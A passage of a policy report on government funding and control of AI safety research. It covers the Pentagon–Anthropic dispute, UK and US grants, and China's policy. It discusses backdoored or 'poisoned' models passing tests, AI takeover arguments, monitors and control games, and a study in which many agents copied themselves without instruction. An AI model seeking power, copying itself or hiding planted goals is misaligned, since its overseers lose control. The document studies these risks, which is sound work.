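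The Pentagon's spending gave it little leverage. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The ban on dealings with contractors was a much greater threat. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about it, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue that year. A government can evidently put far more pressure on a supplier by threatening the supplier's other customers than by ending its own contract.

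### Two courts and two laws

Because the Pentagon had used two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
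| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

In the California case, the government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. The judge found no reason to suspect this, noting that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

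The appeals court thought Anthropic's influence over later versions was enough. Anthropic's training shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the majority wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Under the 2018 law, good intentions made no difference. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deceit and subversion, not a company openly enforcing limits the government dislikes, and she warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat.

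The judges disagreed about the wording of two laws and about whether a buyer can find out what a supplier has trained a model to do. The California court relied on the Pentagon's tests, which may be weaker than it assumed, since the deliberately corrupted models that CNAS describes passed standard safety tests. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so excluding one supplier doesn't solve the problem. Better methods of finding planted behaviour would help with every supplier and with alignment, so a government that distrusts its suppliers has a selfish reason to fund research on such methods.

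In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing. As of December 2026, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands unless a court overturns it, even though Anthropic won in California.

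Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new model, Mythos. This deployment is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

### What OpenAI agreed to

The Pentagon had other suppliers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of military ties with OpenAI, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic. Hours after Hegseth's announcement on 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work.

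OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. It said it shared Anthropic's two red lines and had a third, against leaving high-stakes decisions about people to automated systems. Its contract refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on these subjects. As practical safeguards, OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud and not on weapons, it would control its own safety software, and employees with security clearance would stay involved. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans.

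The main difference was that Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses that the law allows. OpenAI's published clause on weapons rules out independent control by AI only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons that the policy allows.

In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". But Anthropic's limits were only contractual. It couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude or enforce its terms by technical means. If OpenAI's software works as described, OpenAI has more practical ability to interfere than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI but cited the danger of interference against Anthropic, which suggests that it cared most about who makes the final decision on what is allowed.

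### Whom should a controllable system obey?

The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who is authorised to control a model.

Suppose an analyst asks a model to combine social media posts with location data the government bought legally, and to list everyone who attended a protest. A Pentagon lawyer has approved the request, but the supplier's terms forbid it. Models could respond differently even if each were perfectly aligned with the people who specified its goals. A model trained to obey its user will produce the list, and one trained to follow its maker's policy will refuse. A model trained to obey the law will have to judge for itself whether the lawyer is right, which neither the Pentagon nor the supplier may want it to do.

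Research on following instructions therefore can't settle the question, but it makes whichever answer the buyer and supplier choose more effective. CNAS notes that leading developers now write specifications that rank the authorities a model should follow. Some authority has to rank first, and a military buyer will usually want that to be its own chain of command.

### When a refusal looks like a fault

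In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. But government lawyers later cited the incident as a reason to distrust the company.

Refusals can be expensive when an AI agent works through many steps. Suppose a model refuses 2 percent of military requests and a mission takes 50 steps. If each refusal is independent of the others, the chance of finishing without one is

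0.98^50 = 0.36

or 36 percent. With a refusal rate of 0.1 percent it would be 95 percent. To a commander whose mission has stopped at step 40, it makes little difference whether the model had a software fault or was following a rule about weapons.

Real refusals probably cluster around certain subjects, so some missions would always finish and others would always stop. This pattern is much less disruptive because people can plan around it. A supplier could reduce the disruption further by training a model to object before the mission starts and to give the same answer however an officer words the request. Even a buyer who disliked the limits would find this reliability research useful.

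It wouldn't satisfy a buyer who wants no refusals at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one of the appeals judges who later ruled for the Pentagon worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". That description covers both a model that misunderstands an order and one that understands it but refuses. More training on military tasks may fix the misunderstanding, but the supplier may have built in the refusal deliberately. Removing it makes the model more reliable for the buyer and also removes a barrier to misuse.

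### Does obedience to a state make the world safer?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that alignment may reduce one risk of catastrophe while creating another. They consider future systems that surpass people at virtually all intellectual work. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a misaligned system might take control from humanity to pursue its own. An aligned system would pursue the goals of the people who direct it. A small group with the only such system could use it to dominate everyone else, which would be practical only because the system followed orders.

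The first half of the argument is controversial. One objection is that a moderate amount of power may serve most goals about as well as an extreme amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that some goals, such as maximising pleasure, have no natural stopping point, and that a sufficiently superior system could take power with little effort. Another objection is that AI may act from many habits rather than consistently pursue one goal. They reply that such a system could still plan, and that training could favour power-seeking habits because they are useful. They consider the takeover argument credible but not established.

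If both dangers are real, better alignment lowers the total risk only if it reduces the chance of takeover by more than it raises the chance of misuse. These invented figures show how the answer could go either way:

| | Chance of AI takeover | Chance of catastrophic misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor alignment | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Good alignment, strong limits on those in charge | 2% | 3% | 5% |
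| Good alignment, weak limits on those in charge | 2% | 12% | 14% |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, although other approaches need not. They recommend robustness, methods of controlling AI systems, and especially good governance.

Methods that make a model obey the Pentagon would also work for a dictator's army, and both could use published research. Some alignment research could therefore greatly benefit one country while harming the world overall. This complicates the idea that countries will fund global safety because the research benefits them.

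But an army in a hurry may use a disobedient system if it can't get an obedient one, so withholding alignment research could reduce control over military AI systems without reducing their number. Imperfect alignment isn't much protection against misuse either, since a dictator could do great harm with a system that obeys most of the time. Courts, soldiers, voters and foreign governments can sometimes stop a person who abuses power, but they might be unable to stop a superhuman system that had already taken power.

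This is a convincing case for research that finds hidden goals or keeps a system from escaping control, but a much weaker one for training that simply removes refusals. A model can refuse to put a whole population under surveillance and still have no hidden goals, so a government could buy protection from takeover without buying complete obedience. "Any lawful use" terms give suppliers little reason to offer such a model.

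Congress could make such a combination easier to buy by writing limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude whatever Congress had forbidden, and the Pentagon wouldn't need to give a company a veto. But the limits would bind only the United States, and a future Congress could repeal them.

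## Civilian science funding in the United States and Britain

Defence agencies want AI that works on the next mission, so they naturally favour research on reliability. Civilian science agencies run no military missions, so if they also favour reliability in their grants, military need cannot be the only cause.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which helps run AI Forge, is a major funder of American university research. Congress founded it in 1950 to serve national prosperity and defence as well as science. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar duties to its own public, but in 2025 it started a fund for alignment research that now pays for projects in eight countries.

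### How NSF divided its AI grants

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates how much of NSF's AI funding went to making AI trustworthy in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The researchers searched the grants of NSF's computing directorate for AI terms, found about 1,000 a year, and picked 100 at random from each year. They read each title and abstract and discarded the grants that weren't about AI. They then classified the rest by main purpose, as making AI more capable, applying it to another field, or working on one of four kinds of trustworthiness.

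| Area | Share of AI funding | A project that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | Teaching a vision system to learn useful patterns instead of accidental ones |
| Interpretability | About 2% | Finding which features of a CV make a ranking program favour it |
| Fairness | About 2% | Removing racial or gender bias from a model |
| Privacy | Under 1% in 2018, about 5 or 6% in 2022 | Training a model without using private data |

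The four areas together usually received 10 to 15 percent, or about 18 percent including grants with a secondary interest in them. The total showed no clear trend, although government strategies increasingly emphasized trustworthy AI over the same years.

Robustness received three times as much funding as interpretability. This fits the idea that funding is skewed toward research with commercial and military uses, since companies and armies both want robust systems. But the figures are rough. If about 70 of each year's 100 grants concerned AI and all were the same size, 2 percent would be one or two grants, and four or five grants could account for the rise in privacy research. The Federation also warns that sorting the grants depended on individual judgement.

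The categories are a bigger problem for anyone looking for skew, because none of them separates misalignment from ordinary error. A study of hidden goals would have counted as robustness or interpretability. The period also ended two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few academics worked on alignment.

### A programme for safety

In February 2023, NSF invited proposals for research on safe systems that learn from data. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) set aside $20 million over two years, with up to $1.5 million per project. NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, two linked American charitable funders. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. NSF published a description of every project in the programme.

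The rules allowed alignment research. NSF wanted work on silent failures, including cases where a system was "competently achieving unintended objectives", and on ways to inspect a model's internal logic. It excluded projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate, which should have kept out much of the capability work that Ren and colleagues later called safetywashing. It also excluded work on defence against deliberate attackers, which is the kind of robustness that matters most to an army.

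The first 11 awards totalled $10.9 million. According to NSF, a University of Virginia project tests self-driving software in rare but realistic situations likely to make it crash, then strengthens the software against them. Researchers at Virginia Tech and Berkeley are studying power systems under unusual conditions, and a Princeton team is building a supervisor that watches a robot and steps in when the robot is about to do something unsafe. Only two of the 11 awards clearly concern generative AI. One funds a Harvard project seeking mathematical assurances that such systems will not stray from their intended behaviour, now or in the long term.

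All of this work is useful, and some of it may also apply to language models. A method that detects when a car has entered unfamiliar conditions, for example, might also detect when a language model has. But the programme spent most of its money on machines whose faults people can already see, even though part of that money came from a donor worried about advanced AI. At least one more award began in October 2024, according to the research network CPS-VO, and NSF has since archived the call for proposals.

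### The 2026 and 2027 budgets

For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress instead provided $8.75 billion, a 3 percent cut, according to the university association AAU. The administration tried again for 2027. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) requests $3.96 billion, not counting $900 million for an Antarctic ship.

NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025 and requested $655 million for 2026 and again for 2027. AI is a priority in both requests, and its share of the agency's budget would rise from about 11 to 17 percent, but its funding would fall by about a third.

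The wording of NSF's budget requests has moved towards safety. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the relevant chapter of the 2026 request, NSF promised research on "explainability and robustness". The 2027 request names "interpretability, control and robustness", the same three subjects as the Action Plan. They appear in a long list with computer vision, robotics and networking, and NSF gives no amount for them, so it could keep its promise while spending almost nothing on control.

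NSF justifies public funding partly by additionality, saying it wants AI development to serve the public and not be "driven solely by near-term market forces". But it also describes its whole portfolio as a way to turn public investment into strategic advantage, and its new AI institutes will focus on AI for science and on combining AI with quantum technology. Scientific American (2026) reports that the White House has pledged $5 billion for AI in science, partly from NSF's budget, in a year when total federal research funding is due to fall.

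Congress has until 11 December to settle NSF's 2027 budget. A House committee approved $7 billion in May, a 20 percent cut, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026) reports that senators want a modest increase. The difference between the two proposals is far larger than anything NSF has ever spent on AI safety.

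### From "Safety" to "Security"

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks, and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also formed a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

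This was partly a turn towards national benefits, such as reducing fraud against British pensioners. But research on losing control of AI continued, and five months later the institute announced its largest commitment to alignment. The call for proposals, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, describes the work in terms of security. It covers how to prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they are trying to, and how to design systems that don't try.

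Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that studying future risks differs from studying present ones. AI companies already have safeguards against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute's staff can try to break them. When the staff began to study control, no company had any defences in place, so they had to play games in which one team invented defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. Irving considers loss of control harder to study than misuse, because people disagree widely about how plausible it is and what form it would take, and he calls alignment "subtler still".

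### The Alignment Project

The fund opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, that was more than the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight the year before. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million.

The money comes from a coalition that includes the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several charities. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* doesn't break down the rest, which is at most £21.4 million from British taxpayers and all other funders combined. The coalition is closer to the five cooperating states in the earlier worked example than to one state paying alone, though Britain started the fund before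 most of the partners' money had arrived.

UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. Sixty won grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, along with computing resources and advice from the institute's researchers.

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with two parts. One proposes hypotheses and the other checks them, and because they communicate in ordinary language, people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little drive of its own as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive.
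- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying incentives. An employer can't make a worker forget what he has seen, but a developer can decide what an AI system remembers, and that may offer new ways to control it.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers usually can't predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. If they could, they might be able to steer it away from simple, misaligned ones.

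The third project might also make training faster, so an AI company could want it for commercial reasons. The first two would be much less useful to a company this year. UK AISI expects LawZero's work to help with aligning superintelligent systems, which is very far from a defence ministry's present needs.

By the logic of skew, Britain should not have paid for this research, because it produces about 3 percent of the world's economic output and would receive only a small part of any global benefit. Britain also let much of the money go abroad, whereas NSF's safety programme was open only to US institutions.

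The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents the fund as having national benefits, including building public trust in AI as it transforms public services and confirming Britain's place as a leader in AI research. Such leadership can benefit a medium-sized country. Irving recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of an international agreement on AI safety.

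But Britain may not need those benefits to justify the £27 million cost. British officials commonly value preventing a death at around £2 million, and the country has about 69 million people. The spending is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in Britain by one in five million.

By the same calculation, if officials believed that research could lower the chance by one in 100,000, they should have been willing to pay about £1.4 billion, which is far more than the fund. Either they doubt that research can do so much, they don't make decisions this way, or they couldn't find enough good projects.

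In February the government said applications for a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The first round shows that a state can fund research on aligning superhuman AI, but this research needs years of work, and researchers can't rely on a fund that may not return.

### From a government team to a $160 million charity

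By then several of the people behind the fund had left. In June 2026 researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, formed a non-profit called Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). They later renamed it Resolution. Irving, a co-founder, says he left AISI for family reasons, to move back to California, and that he will still advise the institute.

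Resolution wants reasons to be confident in a system before anyone trains it. One approach is to prove that a training method will make unsafe behaviour rare if training goes on long enough and certain assumptions hold. Such proofs exist for some simple learning systems but not for neural networks. Resolution's researchers don't expect to close that gap completely, but they hope to move real training closer to the conditions under which the proofs would apply, and to have AI systems do much of the mathematics. They acknowledge that each of their ideas will probably fail by itself.

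According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving has promised $108 million and will add $52 million if Resolution hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and a past partner of NSF, is Resolution's only donor so far.

| | NSF's safety programme | Alignment Project | Grant to Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
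| Money | $20 million planned | £27 million (about $36 million) | $108 million, up to $160 million |
| Recipients | US institutions | 60 projects in eight countries | One non-profit, which may pass on a little |
| Largest single award | $1.5 million | £1 million | The whole grant |
| Time taken | Under a year from call to first awards | Seven months from launch to awards | Six weeks from first conversation to confirmation |

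Coefficient Giving gave Resolution more than four times what Britain's whole coalition had raised. A finance minister could take this as a reason to stop funding the work, since a state can free ride on a charity as easily as on another state. But the grant may be partly a result of public spending. AISI's alignment team worked with Timaeus while the team was still in government, and Resolution describes that experience as one of the main reasons for joining forces. Without the British team, Coefficient Giving might have had no such organisation to fund.

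Depending on a single donor is also risky, and Resolution hopes to find others. It stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could speak out if it finds that alignment is harder than the companies think. A government institute can also speak out, but only if ministers allow it.

### Is national interest the reason?

NSF's awards lean towards the reliability of present-day systems, but Britain's fund shows that a state can choose other priorities. National interest might explain the American pattern, though several more ordinary causes would also produce it.

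There may have been too few people to fund. NSF can only choose among the proposals it receives, and in 2023 far more American professors knew how to make a robot safe than how to align a superhuman system. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers still limits what funders can spend, and acknowledges that its own hiring may worsen the shortage for others. The second part of its grant depends on successful hiring, so its donor evidently sees the same limit.

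The British figures suggest that money was scarce as well. UK AISI turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. At the average award of £450,000, funding all of them would have cost about £18 million. Some were surely too weak to fund, but it would be surprising if all of them were. The fund also attracted mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, so offering funding seems to increase the supply of researchers.

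NSF's demand for measurable results probably mattered more. Every applicant had to define safety precisely and explain how to check that a system had achieved it. Applicants who wanted more than $800,000 also had to plan an experiment on a real system, or NSF would return the proposal unread. This requirement is easier to meet for self-driving cars, which already exist, than for superhuman AI, where researchers can test only weaker models and must argue that the results will carry over. NSF also accepted mathematical proof, which is how the Harvard project could qualify, but few alignment problems are ready to be tackled that way.

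Without these rules, NSF might have funded vague work that no one could judge, which is a particular risk with research on distant dangers. But the rules would have favoured reliability even if every NSF official had cared only about humanity as a whole. Open Philanthropy's involvement also suggests this. It contributed to the programme because of its concern about advanced AI, but most of the resulting work was on cars, robots and power grids.

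Peer review may add to the effect. Reviewers come from established fields and can judge familiar methods more confidently. In one experiment at an American medical school, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. NSF seems to recognise the problem, because its 2027 request includes trials of "golden tickets", which typically let one enthusiastic reviewer get a proposal funded that the others would reject. The Alignment Project also used expert reviewers, but UK AISI asked for work on misaligned systems and scored proposals on their relevance to it, so a proposal for a better self-driving car would have scored poorly.

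Irving's account of the AI companies also counts against a purely national explanation. He thinks their safety teams work within a narrow range of ideas because they do what is easiest with a company's models and computers, share the same tastes, and fall into groupthink. These causes are unrelated to a country's interests, though companies have commercial reasons to prefer work that helps their current products.

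National interest explains how much governments spend better than it explains which projects they pick. In its budget requests, NSF presents AI research as a source of American leadership, and it gives a subject that promises little leadership three words and no budget line. The choice of projects depends more on which officials are there to write the call for proposals and how they write it, which is easy to change. NSF could reserve a tenth of its AI budget for misalignment in systems that people can't check, let applicants report on weaker models or prove partial results, and recruit reviewers who know the subject. At the level of the 2027 request, the reserved tenth would be about $66 million a year, nearly twice what the Alignment Project raised in total.

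## China's policy of pairing AI development with security

In the United States and Britain, the officials who wrote calls for proposals greatly influenced which safety research got money. In China, national plans and party leaders' speeches shape budgets and regulators' agendas for years. On AI, these texts repeatedly instruct officials to plan development and security together. In principle, safety then doesn't have to compete with growth for attention, because the same plan requires both. But the instruction supports research on controlling very capable AI only if "security" includes such control and funding follows.

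### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so it covers protection from accidents and from attackers. *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's translation project DigiChina, discusses a phrase that Xi Jinping has used about AI since 2018. The phrase can mean "safe, reliable and controllable" or "secure, reliable and controllable", and the editor thinks neither translation is always right. Ding uses both words in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

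The term *anquan*, which means both safety and security, covers a wide range of AI risks. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in 2024. The risks it lists include chatbots that make things up, content that threatens "ideological security", help for people building biological weapons, and AI that tries to seize control from humans. The framework also lists foreign export restrictions that cut off China's supply of chips. American officials defend the same restrictions as a security measure.

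"Controllable" is ambiguous too. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, is the official report on a speech Xi gave that April. Xi asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but also for "autonomously controllable" chips and software. The second phrase reflects his concern about relying on American suppliers, not about AI disobeying people. A Chinese budget for controllable AI could therefore pay for a chip factory.

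### What the official texts ask for

| Text | What it requires or funds | Does it name loss of human control? |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | Research projects, industry targets, and the ability to assess and control AI security by 2025 | Only vaguely, as "robot alienation" |
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | A system for overseeing AI safety | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Voluntary guidance, including research on explainability | Yes |
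| Xi's remarks to the Politburo, April 2025 | Risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Voluntary guidance, with risk grades and emergency shut-offs | Yes, in more detail |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | State support for AI research, data and computing, and better risk monitoring | No |
| Five-Year Plan for 2026–2030 | Research on interpretability and AI security, plus registration, assessment and emergency response | No |

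The texts that describe an AI takeover don't bind anyone. The law and the Five-Year Plan, which do have force, leave it out.

The 2017 plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set a target of more than 1 trillion yuan a year for China's core AI industry by 2030, but no comparable figure for safety. The State Council told officials to focus on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term. The term "robot alienation", which probably means robots turning against the people they serve, appears once, among problems for countries to study together.

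The Communist Party's Central Committee set out its economic reforms at the Third Plenum in 2024. The decision it adopted there mentions AI safety in one clause, next to disaster response, food safety and biosecurity. The party leadership thus treated AI as a public danger that the state has a duty to manage, but didn't describe the oversight system it wanted.

Xi went further in April 2025, when he told the Politburo, the party's top leaders, that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges", though he didn't name any. Experts in the DigiChina collection disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little the message had changed since 2018. Xi didn't mention language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the scientist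 who lectured the Politburo that day was a specialist in computer vision.

Toner was right about the speech, but officials did act on it. Xi had asked for emergency response systems, and five months later TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. The Five-Year Plan repeats his request almost word for word. When someone in a Chinese ministry needs to justify a project, quoting Xi can help more than making a good argument.

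The new article on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law doesn't create any new duties for AI developers. AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, points out that the article is in the chapter on what the state will support and promote.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan contains far more about AI safety than the 14th. Its research priorities include interpretability, so scientists can cite the plan when they apply for grants in that field. But *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (AI Safety in China, 2026) found that the only specific dangers mentioned in the plan are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. The plan is also the first to call for exploring paths towards AGI. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, so the goal may be less ambitious than it sounds.

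### How the frameworks would keep AI under control

In the first framework, TC260 warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power. It matched every risk with a technical remedy, which in this case was emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas. Such controls would help if a system running a power grid misbehaved, but they would help much less against the danger TC260 described, because a system that had copied itself elsewhere would survive when the grid's operator switched off the original.

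The second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework adds principles under which people keep the final decision at critical stages, and proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). It warns that AI may make sudden, "beyond-expectation" leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). It also adds principles for grading how serious a risk is (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*).

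A shut-off switch is a sensible precaution, but it works only if someone notices the problem in time and the system can't bypass it. Detecting a hidden goal in a model is a research problem, and the frameworks' main answer is a general call for better explainability. In the 2024 version, TC260 wanted explainability research to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems", which could cover a misaligned model as well as an ordinary fault.

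TC260 released a third version in September 2026. The same month, according to AI Safety in China, China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology.

### What the state buys

None of these texts gives a funding figure for safety research. The government is much more specific about growth. At the parliamentary meeting that approved the Five-Year Plan, the head of the state planning agency projected that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan (about $1.4 trillion) by 2030.

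Some grants clearly serve both development and security. In the early 2020s the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which funds much of the country's basic research, started a major programme on AI methods that are easier to explain and more widely usable. A bank could use the results to learn why its model refused a loan, and a researcher could use them to look for hidden goals in a model.

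Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of advanced AI over six months, with 11 research groups writing a large share of them. The count gives only a rough idea of how much research China does, and it doesn't measure state funding for safety, since a professor on a state salary can write such a paper without a safety grant. But it shows that Chinese researchers were working on the subject before Xi called the risks unprecedented.

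The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has studied one of the dangers in the frameworks by testing whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. In one scenario an agent faced a surge in demand, and in another it was about to lose some of its computing resources. The researchers checked whether the agent recognised a need to act, decided to copy itself, succeeded, and confirmed that the copy had done its job. More than half of the 21 models tested showed some tendency towards uncontrolled copying.

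The first scenario is weak evidence of anything sinister, because a human engineer might also start another copy of a busy program. Copying in response to a loss of resources is more worrying. The research also has a commercial use, since companies don't want agents to run up their computing bills by starting copies nobody asked for. Even so, a state that funded only the research its army and exporters needed this year would probably not have chosen this experiment.

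Other state-linked institutes have worked on more immediate problems, in AI systems that people already use. After OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, alarmed the Chinese authorities in 2026, the Beijing AI Safety Institute built a tool for checking the agent's security. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at two universities and a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also disclosed a weakness in OpenClaw and supplied a fix.

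#### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's nearest equivalent to Britain's AI Security Institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in early 2025. Its name reflects the official pairing of development and security. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its prominent figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council.

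The association is a network of existing institutions, whereas the British institute has its own researchers and testing programme. In July 2025 the association hosted the first main session on AI safety at China's largest AI conference, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. The session was useful for talking to foreigners and for making the subject respectable at home, but it doesn't fund research.

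The association may also lose its role as China's representative abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the role will pass to the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China wants other countries to join. The Five-Year Plan supports that organization by name.

#### Standards with pass marks

The most precise safety requirements concern what chatbots tell the public. Under 2023 rules, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence opinion. TC260's 2024 requirements explain how to test such a service. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it ought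 to answer.

These last two limits express the pairing of development and security in numbers. A chatbot that refused every request would be secure, but nobody would use it. The first category of forbidden content covers violations of "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. TC260 also advised companies to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no pass mark for either.

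The guidelines on AI emergencies have a similar gap. They cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but don't mention loss of control. If an agent copied itself onto another company's servers, officials would probably have to record it as a cyberattack. The guidelines also sort incidents into four levels of severity and set out when companies should alert the authorities. These rules could still save time in such a case, because the company would know whom to call.

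China is starting to close a gap in its standards for AI agents. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report in which a standards body lists 11 threats from AI agents and proposes eight new standards. CAICT also runs safety assessments, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for the first round of 2026. Companies have a commercial reason to take part because they can show customers that they passed.

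### Can the Chinese army trust its own AI?

The 2017 plan called for AI to support military command, war games and equipment, and for civilian and military researchers to share their results. But when Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI in warfare in 2024, he found that many Chinese defence experts saw unreliable technology as a serious obstacle. They worried that commanders would not understand how a system reached its advice, that enemies could deceive or hack it, and that the army lacked good data for training and testing.

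The shortage of data is a particular problem for China, which has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its army can train models on exercises, but a model trained only on them may fail when an enemy does something the planners didn't think of. These worries overlap with the problems DARPA has set American universities.

The People's Liberation Army also has a political reason to want obedient machines. It belongs to the Communist Party, whose leaders have always insisted on controlling it. A weapon that acts on its own judgement would threaten that control even if its judgement were good. China told a United Nations weapons conference in 2021 that weapons must stay under human control and that people must be able to stop them at any time. At the Security Council in September 2025, its vice foreign minister again called for human control of AI.

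These articles and statements suggest that the Chinese army would gain from reliability research much as the American army would. If both armies want this research, either could start funding it without a treaty. But the sources don't show what the Chinese army funds. An officer may write about unreliable AI because his superiors are ignoring it, and a government can ask others to restrain their autonomous weapons while developing its own.

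### What is the pairing really for?

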